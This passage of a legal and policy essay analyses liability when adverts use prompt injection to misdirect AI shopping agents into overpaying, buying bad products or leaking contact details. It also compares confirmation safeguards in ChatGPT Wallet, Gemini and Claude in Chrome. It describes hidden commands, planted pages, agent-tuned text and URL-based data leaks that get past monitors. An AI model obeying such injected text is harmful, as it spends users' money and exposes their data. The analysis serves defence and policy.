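A user can easily show that the loss was foreseeable. Google explains prompt injection to its users and lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among Gemini's possible mistakes. But American and English courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. They want to avoid unlimited liability and to let a contract's terms govern disputes between its parties. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), for example, the California Supreme Court refused to let a borrower sue his bank in negligence for mishandling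 his request to change his mortgage.

Outcomes A and B involve only financial loss, which claimants generally cannot recover in negligence under English law. There is an exception when the defendant has taken on responsibility for a task and the claimant has reasonably relied on this. A provider that offers to do someone's shopping arguably falls within this exception, but it would cite its terms as evidence that it took on no such responsibility.

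If a court allowed the claim, it would have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology whose makers admit they cannot fully secure it. A provider is not negligent merely because one attack succeeded. But a provider that knows its model will sometimes follow instructions in an advert also has to consider how to limit the damage.

American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

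*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the loss without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Take the earlier illustration, in which one shopping task in 10,000 met an adversarial advert and about 14 attacks per million tasks succeeded. If each success made the user overspend by $140, the expected loss would be $1,960 per million tasks. For a provider handling 100 million tasks a year, that is $196,000.

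A simple program that compares the checkout total with the user's limit would probably cost less than that to build and run. It would also catch purchases that exceeded the limit for other reasons, such as a misread price. On these figures, a provider that left out this check would look careless in outcome A.

Asking the user to approve every purchase is harder to justify by the same calculation. If each approval takes ten seconds, a million approvals take nearly 2,800 hours. At $20 an hour, that costs about $56,000, far more than $1,960. The answer would reverse if the agent met such an advert in one task in 100, and nobody has measured the real rate. The calculation also leaves out any other mistakes that users might catch when approving purchases.

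A simple price check would not help in outcome B, so the user would have to show that the provider neglected some other protection, perhaps by keeping a model or harness that was much easier to mislead than the alternatives. Experiments have found such differences, but a provider could fairly respond that a safer harness can also be less capable. In outcome C, the user could argue that the agent should have asked before giving her phone number to a company that did not need it.

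According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that care considered reasonable today may look like negligence once industry standards settle. Matching competitors' precautions is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not provide them.

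The provider may also blame the user, and American and English courts often reduce damages when the claimant was also careless. If she approved a request that clearly showed $240, she would probably lose much or all of her claim. Stern and Greenwood advise providers to let customers review purchases, because a customer who could have corrected an error and did not has arguably accepted the purchase.

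It is less reasonable to expect the user to watch the agent all the time. Google calls monitoring the most important protection, but it also offers a version of its agent that can keep working in a remote browser after the user closes her computer.

### When a third party is the main wrongdoer

A provider could admit that it was careless and still argue that the advertiser caused the loss. Courts often treat a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing as breaking the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm. They are less likely to do so if the stranger did what the defendant should have guarded against.

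In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took her jewellery. The decorator had to pay because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. Likewise, protection against prompt injection is meant to stop strangers from directing the agent, so a careless provider should not automatically escape liability because an advertiser misdirected it.

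The user must still show that better protection would have made a difference. That is easy in outcome A, where a working price check would have stopped the payment. It is harder in outcome B, where the listing may have contained lies that would have fooled even a carefully designed agent or a careful person.

California also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, under a law called AB 316 that took effect on January 1, 2026. The agent's provider can still argue that the advertiser caused the loss, that the provider took reasonable care or that the user was partly to blame.

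The law also applies to people who use AI. In theory, if the user's agent harmed somebody else and that person sued her, she could not defend herself either by saying that the agent acted on its own.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Commentators on responsibility for AI often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight to Toronto. Moffatt read in an answer from the airline's chatbot that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full price, and Air Canada refused to give a partial refund.

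Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the reduced fare.

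The decision does not bind other courts, and Hedley (2024) called its analysis rather superficial in an email to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. But a court elsewhere is unlikely to let a company avoid responsibility for its own chatbot, and in California AB 316 now rules out the most obvious argument for doing so.

The Air Canada decision is much less certain to help the user of a misdirected agent. Air Canada's own chatbot made a false statement about the airline's own fares, without interference from an outsider. When an advert misdirects an agent, the agent's provider is neither the seller nor the source of the false information. Air Canada also mentioned its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether they protected the airline. An agent provider would probably submit its terms.

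*Moffatt* is more useful if the agent recommends a product and the user then buys it herself. The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, one of the main exceptions to the rule against recovering purely financial loss. If the agent in outcome B repeats the advert's lie that the $95 speaker is waterproof and well reviewed, and the user orders it, the provider's software has made a false statement on which she relied, much as the chatbot did in *Moffatt*. Whether her reliance was reasonable may depend on how clearly the provider had told her to check, since OpenAI and Anthropic both warn users not to rely on output without checking it.

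If the agent buys the speaker without telling her anything, she has no statement to rely on. A provider could therefore be more exposed to liability for a bad recommendation than for a bad purchase, which seems the wrong way round.

### The new EU rules on defective products

Under product liability law, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this to software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and treats their developers as manufacturers. The directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, although an update that substantially changes an agent may make it a new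 product.

Several of the directive's rules seem to fit the case of a misdirected agent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update after the sale. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the third party's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The directive gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability in their terms.

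But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss and privacy infringements do not by themselves trigger liability under it.

The users in outcomes A and B have suffered only financial losses. The user in outcome A has less money, but her speaker is undamaged. The speaker in outcome B may be defective, but the directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself, and the provider did not make the speaker. Outcome C is a privacy infringement. The directive distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data and leaves leaks to data protection law.

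The directive would matter if an advert caused an agent to delete the user's only copies of her family photographs. She could then claim the restoration costs from the company that provides the agent, even though the advertiser was the main wrongdoer. The directive removes some of the biggest obstacles to a negligence claim, but only for kinds of harm that a shopping agent will rarely cause.

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is still based on the old directive and does not cover purely financial loss either. American product liability law has a similar restriction. Lawyers are now testing how far that law applies to AI. PYMNTS reported that Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI on the theory that an AI product can be defectively designed or lack adequate safeguards.

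### EU laws written for AI

A second EU directive might have helped users with claims that the product liability rules don't cover. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove under national law. If a claimant showed that a provider had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. For ordinary systems such as shopping agents, this presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

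The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The user must therefore prove causation under the national law that applies to her.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand such a system's limits, override its decisions and stop it. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not buying speakers. The Act also does not give people a right to compensation. A breach of the Act could support a negligence claim under national law, but the Act usually places no oversight duty on a shopping agent's provider.

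Some of the Act's other rules affect shopping agents. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess serious risks and protect the models against attack. These rules may make agents safer, but the user would not get the $240 back under them.

### When the agent gives away data

In Europe, the user's main remedy in outcome C is data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides how and why to process personal data must keep the data secure. An agent provider probably has this duty for much of what its agent does, although it might argue that it was only following the user's instructions.

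The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax authority that the authority had to prove its security had been adequate, although the theft alone did not show that it wasn't. The authority could not escape liability merely because criminals were responsible. The court also held that a well-founded fear of future misuse can count as damage. The user in outcome C could rely on these rulings, but she would still need to show some actual harm, and any award for a leaked address and phone number would probably be small.

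She can also ask the provider for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. This may include the record of the agent's session, which would help her prove what happened. The GDPR also gives her a right to have the advertiser delete her details, though a dishonest advertiser may ignore the request.

The UK has kept most of these rules. However, its Supreme Court held in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case under the earlier data protection law, that losing control of personal data is not enough alone for compensation. In the United States, federal courts require concrete harm. California lets people claim fixed sums after some data breaches without proving a loss, but only for certain sensitive data, such as social security numbers, and not for addresses or phone numbers.

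### Can regulators act instead?

A regulator can act for many users at once and doesn't have to sue under the provider's terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A provider would be an obvious target if it advertised that its agent always asks before paying, when the agent often didn't. Stern and Greenwood think state attorneys general might also investigate if agents' mistakes are frequent or serious enough.

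If the provider made no false claims, the FTC would have to show that its conduct was unfair. Conduct is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the conduct's benefits. A small loss per person can count as substantial injury if many people suffer it. Providers would argue that users could avoid the injury by monitoring their agents, but that argument is less convincing when the instruction that misdirected the agent is invisible to humans.

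Two earlier cases would help the FTC. In 2015, a federal appeals court let it pursue the hotel company Wyndham over weak security that hackers had exploited, so criminal interference does not rule out an unfairness claim. In 2016, a court found that Amazon had unfairly billed parents, without their informed consent, for purchases their children made inside apps. More than $70 million in charges later became eligible for refunds. The parents had given their children a device connected to a payment account, much as the user in outcome A gave her agent access to her card.

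A provider that handles the payment or earns a commission on the sale most resembles Amazon, which charged the parents' accounts itself. By contrast, many agents only enter the user's card details on someone else's website.

Even a successful case might not get the user's money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of getting refunds through the federal courts. The agency can still seek them by slower routes, or when a company has broken a specific rule. European regulators can also act against unfair terms and misleading claims. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. It can also, without going to court first, order them to compensate consumers.

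## What are the advertiser, the ad platform and the merchant answerable for?

An advertiser who gets a purchase by lying to an agent probably commits fraud in the United States, the EU and the UK. Secret commands to an agent may also break computer-misuse law. A true advert that exploits how agents choose is much harder to challenge.

In practice, the user will rarely find the advertiser. The ad platform is easier to find, but American law largely protects it, and European law generally holds it liable only once it knows about the advert. An honest merchant can usually keep the money.

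### Fraud and computer misuse

Fraud law covers lies to software fairly well. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement to gain something or cause somebody a loss. Nobody has to believe the statement, and the Act expressly includes statements submitted to a machine. The seller in outcome B could therefore be guilty even if only an agent read the advert.

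American prosecutors would probably use the federal wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to get money through false statements sent electronically. The scheme does not have to succeed, but the falsehood must be material. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court described a material statement as one that could influence the decision-maker who receives it. An advertiser could argue that only a person can be a decision-maker, but the agent decides for the user, who loses the money.

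In Germany, ordinary fraud requires a human to hold a mistaken belief, so parliament added a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986. It covers causing a loss by improperly influencing the result of data processing. A 2019 EU directive on payment fraud requires member states to have a similar offence.

A bare command to buy something is neither true nor false, so it fits computer-misuse law better than fraud. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make a computer perform any function to get access to data one knows one has no right to access. This offence comes close to covering outcome C, where the agent gives away the user's contact details.

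The advertiser might argue that the user consented to whatever her agent found when she sent it to read web pages. The High Court rejected a similar argument in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), in which a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. It held that the company's consent to receive email did not cover messages meant to disrupt its system.

The American equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), may be less useful. Many of its offences require someone to access a computer without permission, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court interpreted "access" narrowly in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's browser and send instructions to its agent for navigating Amazon's site. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed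 Amazon's computers, with the agent as her tool.

An advertiser, too, could argue that it only sent the agent text. But the court left open whether a company with more control over an agent might gain access through it. Prosecutors could also use a part of the CFAA that covers intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a command. Damage here includes impairing a program's integrity. It is unclear whether an agent following an advert's instructions counts as damage, since the software still works as its developer built it to.

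Prosecutors have a weaker case when an advert is truthful. The method that Davidson and colleagues tested involves planting false pages elsewhere on the web, which could support a fraud charge if investigators can connect them to the seller. But an advertiser could instead test hundreds of accurate descriptions and use the one that a popular model ranks highest, which is probably not fraud in any of these countries.

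### Can an advert deceive if no person reads it?

Advertising law covers more than fraud and generally does not require dishonest intent, but its tests are based on a human reader. Since 1983, the FTC has treated an advert as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

An advertiser who hides text where only agents will read it can argue that no consumer saw the claim, so no consumer believed it. The advertiser can also argue that the reasonable-consumer test protects sellers from eccentric readings. In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC said it would not hold a seller liable for misleading the few people who might think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Language models make mistakes that no sensible person would make, and different models make different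 ones. If a model's misreading were enough to make an advert deceptive, an honest advertiser could break the law with a sentence that every human reader understood.

When an advert targets a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's point of view. People who shop through agents could be such a group, and it is reasonable for them to let their agents read product descriptions. The FTC also does not have to prove that any individual consumer relied on the advert's claims.

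The FTC can also hold a company responsible for a deception that reaches consumers through someone else. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer had labelled underwear as wool although much of it was cotton. The shops that bought it knew this, but the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order because the labels misled the shops' customers. An agent that repeats an advert's false claim when recommending a speaker also passes a deception on to a consumer. The comparison is weaker if the agent buys the speaker without telling the user anything.

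If an advert contains a hidden command, the FTC could call it unfair instead of deceptive, because the test for unfairness does not require anyone to have believed the advert.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It must also be likely to change that consumer's decision about a purchase. The directive defines this as a decision "taken by a consumer", so the advertiser could argue that the agent took it. The user could reply that she decided to buy a speaker when she gave the instruction, and that the advert changed which one she got.

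The EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. A user could argue that relying on an imperfect agent is another ordinary human limitation, though the court was considering psychological biases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans fake reviews and adverts disguised as editorial content outright, whoever reads them, so a regulator does not have to show that they would affect the average consumer.

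The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces, contains similar tests. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) states that consumer law applies "whether decisions are made by people or by AI", and that the effect on consumers' decisions matters more than the novelty of the technology. This gives the user some support, but the paper mainly concerns businesses that use AI to deal with their customers. It does not discuss third-party adverts that misdirect a customer's own agent.

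A true advert that exploits an agent's habits is the hardest case. Davidson and colleagues distinguish claims that a reader can assess and reject from content that exploits how the reader processes information. They note that advertisers already use scarcity and colour to bypass people's deliberate judgement, and that consumer law restricts the abuse of such tactics. But they say that text tuned to how an agent weighs legitimate evidence is hard to classify.

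A court could ask what the user would have thought if her agent had shown her everything it read, though no court appears to have adopted this test yet. She would have refused to obey a hidden command, and a lie about waterproofing would have misled her too. She might also have looked up the invented substance and believed the planted pages. But if the advert had accurately described the speaker's battery life in words that make a model more likely to choose it, she would have little to complain about.

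American consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, although state consumer laws often let them bring similar cases. Competitors can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. If an advert's claim is literally false, courts generally do not require evidence that it misled consumers, so it may matter less that only software read it. The maker of a good speaker that agents passed over also has far more at stake than a user who lost $95.

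An advertiser may not know how its adverts work, because marketing software can test thousands of versions and keep whatever sells. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. In one example, the CMA expects an experienced person to regularly review a marketing campaign run by AI. An advertiser that did not intend to mislead might have a defence to fraud, but probably not under consumer law.

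### Finding the advertiser

The user may not know that an advert misdirected her agent, or which advert it was. Advertising slots often show a different advert each time a page loads, so the one her agent saw may be gone by the time she looks. The advertiser may have used a shell company or a stolen identity, and may be in another country. Even if she finds him, a lawsuit would cost far more than $95.

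A prosecutor or regulator can demand the ad platform's records and combine thousands of small losses into one case, but by then the advertiser may have moved the money. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes such investigations somewhat easier. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must keep a public archive of adverts, including their content and who paid for them, until a year after each advert last appeared. The archive does not have to include the page an advert links to, where an attack may continue after the agent clicks.

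### Why American ad platforms rarely pay

A claim that the ad platform should have checked and rejected the advert will usually fail, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Courts apply this rule to paid adverts as well as users' posts. A similar claim against the review site that displayed the advert will usually fail for the same reason.

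Section 230 does not protect ad platforms from every claim. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), two people sued after buying goods through scam adverts on Facebook. A federal appeals court held that section 230 blocked their negligence claim but not their claim that Meta had broken a promise in its terms to act against such adverts. The user in the speaker example could not bring a similar claim unless she had a contract with the ad platform, which she may never have heard of.

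A platform can also lose protection by helping to create the advert. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over scam adverts that used his image. In 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because Forrest had plausibly alleged that Meta's advertising tools contributed to the adverts' content. If a platform's software rewrote the speaker advert and identified a phrase that made agents click, the user could make a similar argument.

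*FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016) is the most useful case for regulators. LeadClick ran a network of marketers who promoted weight-loss products through fake news sites. It knew about the sites, sometimes asked for changes to them and bought advertising space for them. A federal appeals court held the company liable and denied it section 230 protection because it had taken part in the deception. Most ad platforms are less involved, so the user in the speaker example probably has no claim against the ad platform. Even if section 230 did not protect the platform, a negligence claim would be difficult because American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss.

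### What European ad platforms must do

Under the DSA, a service that hosts other people's content is generally not liable for it unless it knows that the content is illegal, or knows facts that make this obvious, and fails to remove it quickly. No EU country can require it to monitor everything it hosts. The first victims of an adversarial advert therefore have little chance of recovering their money from the platform. But the platform risks liability for later losses if it leaves the advert up after receiving a clear and specific notice. Such a notice may be hard to write if people can't see the attack.

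Online platforms must also label adverts and show who paid for them. This duty may not apply in the speaker example, because a review site that publishes its own articles is probably not an "online platform" under the DSA, and an ad network that fills the site's ad slots may not be one either. A label might not help much, since warning an agent about adverts made almost no difference in the *AdInject* experiments. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including their advertising systems, and this duty could matter more. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

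The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation goes further. A platform that fails to remove fraudulent content after a warning will have to compensate banks that refunded the victims. But this depends on the bank owing a refund, which it probably would not in outcome A or B.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 contains a duty for the largest platforms to prevent "individuals" from encountering fraudulent adverts. The duty depends on codes of practice that the regulator, Ofcom, has to complete. The word "individuals" again raises the problem of who the reader is, because software may be the only reader of an adversarial advert.

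Platforms could also address the problem in their own rules. Davidson and colleagues used an AI model to examine the listing policies of 15 marketplaces, job boards and holiday rental sites, and spot-checked the results. All 15 required listings to describe truthfully what was on offer. Eight banned attempts to manipulate search rankings, for example with hidden text, but none banned content designed to steer an AI agent.

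These policies covered listings, and advertising policies can be stricter. Google's, for example, ban cloaking, which means showing its reviewers something different from what users see. An advertiser who showed harmless text to reviewers and commands to agents would probably break that rule, but a visible, truthful claim would not.

Davidson and colleagues want platforms to prohibit content engineered to steer or hijack agents. They accept that checking every listing would cost too much, but think spot checks could deter some sellers. American platforms have a reason to word such a rule as a restriction on advertisers rather than a promise to users, because after *Calise* a user might be able to enforce the promise.

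### Innocent, knowing and dishonest merchants

If the merchant in outcome A had nothing to do with the advert, it owes the user only what it owes any customer, such as a refund if she cancels in time under EU or UK law.

The merchant may be less innocent if it paid the advertiser a commission. The EU's directive treats anyone acting on a trader's behalf as a trader too, so a regulator could look at the merchant and its marketers together. The FTC can pursue a merchant that knew about a marketer's deception and either took part in it or had the authority to control it. A merchant that avoids finding out how its marketers get their sales may escape the FTC's test, at least until a complaint alerts it to the deception.

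Merchants can learn about a problem from complaints, a sudden rise in returns or a run of strange orders through one marketer's link. If a merchant keeps taking the orders after that, its knowledge may allow the user to undo the contract. Card networks also monitor how often customers dispute a merchant's charges, and can impose fees or stop the merchant taking cards.

If the merchant placed the advert, as in outcome B, the user can bring her claims for misrepresentation and faulty goods directly against the merchant. EU law also gives victims of unfair practices a right to remedies including compensation, a lower price or ending the contract, and the UK has similar rules. A merchant who takes cards must have an account with a bank or payment company and is therefore easier to trace than an advertiser who only collects phone numbers, though the money may still be gone.

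Merchants disagree about who should pay when an agent gets a purchase wrong. The Payments Association, a UK industry body, asked online merchants about a disputed £2,000 purchase by an AI agent. According to TechRound, 24% thought liability should depend on the circumstances, 21% wanted to share it and 18% would hold the AI company liable. The research also found that 58% believed agents had already bought things through their systems.

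A merchant may have its own AI agent, which might deal with the user's agent. Under the CMA's guidance, the merchant is responsible for any false information its agent gives about a speaker. An AI system that handles refunds must also respect customers' right to cancel, which matters to a user trying to return the $240 speaker.

The CMA's research paper includes a case study of a business whose agent shops and manages subscriptions for consumers. It lists risks including hidden incentives behind recommendations and choices that do not reflect the consumer's preferences. It suggests safeguards including mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, detailed logs, and clear liability "if agent acts outside customer instructions". That describes outcome A fairly well. But the CMA calls the safeguards illustrative and does not specify who should be liable, so a user could not base a claim on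 the case study alone.

### Shops that ban agents

Some merchants try to avoid these disputes by keeping agents out. On August 4, the appeals court lifted the temporary order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's agent in March. Amazon had argued partly that the agent created security risks. Smith found the evidence weak because only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's.

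In September, the appeals court refused to change its decision (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of September 20 and filed an amended complaint the next day. Both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The appeals court had expressly left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service.

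Amazon's terms could make it harder for a user to recover a loss. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes clauses in its *Amazon Conditions of Use* that make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and require agents to identify themselves. It also reports that Amazon can close the accounts of users who allow agents that break its rules. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* reports that customers' disputes go to individual arbitration.

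Even so, breaking a ban does not automatically make the user liable for everything that follows. If an advert tricks her agent into buying a $240 speaker, she can argue that the ban has nothing to do with whether she should get her money back.

Whether the agent identified itself may matter more. If it looked like an ordinary browser, the shop has a stronger case that it reasonably believed the customer had placed the order herself. If the agent identified itself and the shop accepted the order anyway, the shop can hardly rely on its ban on agents, and it had a chance to ask for confirmation. Amazon complains that neither Perplexity's agent nor Muse identifies itself. An agent provider that hides its agent to get past a ban may therefore weaken its users' position in a dispute.

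The appeals court treated the agent as the user's tool, which helped Perplexity, but a merchant or bank could also cite that reasoning against a user who says that a purchase was not her act. Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws, including negligence, so a user could still sue the provider.

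When Amazon asked the court to reconsider, it argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' rogue actions (MLex, 2026). Amazon also sells advertising on its site. If one of those adverts misdirected an agent that Amazon had allowed onto the site, the user could cite that argument to claim that Amazon should have guarded against it.

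## What does asking the user to confirm catch, and what does it miss?

A user may struggle to get her money back after a bad purchase, so it is better to prevent one. The usual safeguard is a confirmation step, in which the user must approve a specific action before the agent takes it. This works well for catching a wrong price, but it often misses a bad product at a reasonable price. It also can't stop the agent from disclosing personal data if the disclosure doesn't trigger a prompt. Approving a bad purchase can also weaken the user's legal position, so she may be worse off with a prompt she barely reads than with no prompt.

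### How a purchase with ChatGPT Wallet works

ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature that OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires the user's approval for every purchase. It works with OpenAI's personal agents, which the company calls dots. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describe much the same steps:

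1. The user adds a card to the wallet once.
2. When the agent is ready to buy something, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. She approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
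5. The agent pays with the token, and the charge goes to the user's real card.

An advert may lead the agent to take a $240 speaker to the checkout, but the agent has nothing to pay with until the user approves. The agent never sees the real card number, so an advert cannot cause it to reveal the number.

This protection covers only payments that go through the wallet. Many people save a card with a shop they use often, and if the agent is logged in to the user's account there, one click on "buy" might charge that card without involving the wallet. The biometric check helps show that the right person approved the purchase, but not that she read the screen.

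### Who decides that an action needs approval?

Browser agents from Google and Anthropic follow different rules for when to ask the user to confirm. Google's Gemini in Chrome uses both fixed code and AI models to decide, as Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Before the agent opens a banking or medical site, fixed code checks the address against a list of sensitive sites and asks the user to confirm. The agent also needs the user's permission to sign in with a saved password.

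Google promises less about purchases. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before completing a purchase, and compares this to Google's other safety classifiers, so the safeguard apparently relies on a model to detect whether the next click is a purchase. Google also "aims to" have Gemini ask before it submits a web form or sends a message. In November 2026, Google announced that Gemini could pay with tokenised cards, but said that Gemini still made mistakes and sometimes left the final click to the user (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*).

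Anthropic is stricter about money. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the browser agent from making purchases, creating accounts or handling sensitive card data, whatever the user's settings. The agent must get explicit permission before it enters "potentially sensitive information" into a website. For most other actions, the user can approve each one, let Claude check its own actions and ask when necessary, or turn off both the prompts and the checks. In the newer version of the side panel, Claude checks its own actions by default.

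| | ChatGPT Wallet | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Always asks | Tries to ask, or hands over the last step | Prohibited |
| Giving a website personal details | Outside the wallet's control | Aims to ask before submitting a form | Asks if the details are potentially sensitive |

A persuasive advert doesn't affect fixed code, but fixed code recognises only what its programmers anticipated. A list of banks, for example, won't include a little-known audio shop. A model can recognise an unfamiliar payment page, but an advert that misdirects the agent may also lead the model to classify the next click as harmless. In the attacks by Choi and colleagues, for instance, the agent misidentified the button it was clicking.

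ChatGPT Wallet avoids this problem for payments because a payment fails without a token, and there is no token unless the user has approved. The system therefore doesn't have to recognise that a purchase is about to happen. Personal data is harder to protect this way, since an agent can type a phone number into any box on any page.

### What the user sees in the speaker example

In outcome A, the confirmation screen shows a speaker costing $240. The user asked for one under $100, so she will probably notice and refuse. She might not if she gave the instruction several days earlier or is buying a dozen things at once. Showing her original limit beside the total would help and would cost the provider almost nothing.

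In outcome B, the screen shows a waterproof speaker for $95, which is what she asked for. To discover that the speaker is nearly worthless, she would have to look up the seller, read independent reviews and compare other models, which is the work she gave to the agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval prompts, makes the general point that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

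A better confirmation screen could include some of that information. One participant in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising web agents, wanted the agent to present its top three choices and let the user decide. If the user in outcome B also saw two well-known speakers at similar prices, she might ask why the agent preferred a brand she had never heard of. But the agent also chooses and describes the alternatives, so an advert that distorted its first choice could distort the whole list.

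Outcome C involves no payment, so ChatGPT Wallet never shows a confirmation screen. Claude in Chrome should ask before it enters the user's address and phone number, if it classifies them as sensitive. Gemini should ask before it submits the form. Even if a prompt appears, a request to submit a contact form can look like an ordinary part of shopping.

An agent can also leak data without filling in a form. Parker points out that a model could put private information into a web address and then visit it, which would send the information to whoever runs the site. Chrome therefore uses fixed code to restrict addresses written by the model to known public ones. A user would be unlikely to catch such a leak, because web agents open pages routinely.

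### Why the agent should not write the summary

A confirmation screen is useful only if it describes what will happen. If the agent writes the summary itself and an advert has misled it about the price of a $240 speaker, the summary may list a sale price of $95. The user, who could have corrected the mistake, will then approve a $240 payment without seeing the real price.

Ordinary software should display the total, the merchant's name and the list of items directly from the merchant's checkout data, without letting the model rewrite anything. The payment system should also reject a charge that differs from what the user approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the system carries out. European banks already tie some approvals to an exact amount and recipient.

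Chrome applies a similar principle to one of its automatic checks. Parker describes a separate model that checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's goal, and can veto it if not. This model sees a description of the action but none of the unfiltered page content, so an advert's text cannot reach it directly. The check may stop an agent that suddenly starts changing account settings, but it could approve adding a $95 speaker to the basket, because that serves the goal of buying a speaker.

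Checkout data has the same limitation in outcome B, because the merchant is a reliable source for the price it is about to charge but not for the quality of what it sells. A dishonest merchant will charge the $95 it displays and repeat the listing's claim that the speaker is waterproof in the checkout data.

Some prompts give too little information to be useful, even if that information is accurate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of security designs for agents, found products that ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. Most approval prompts in the products it examined showed a raw computer command on a single line. The equivalent for a shopper would be a prompt to approve "click button 14".

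### How carefully do people read prompts?

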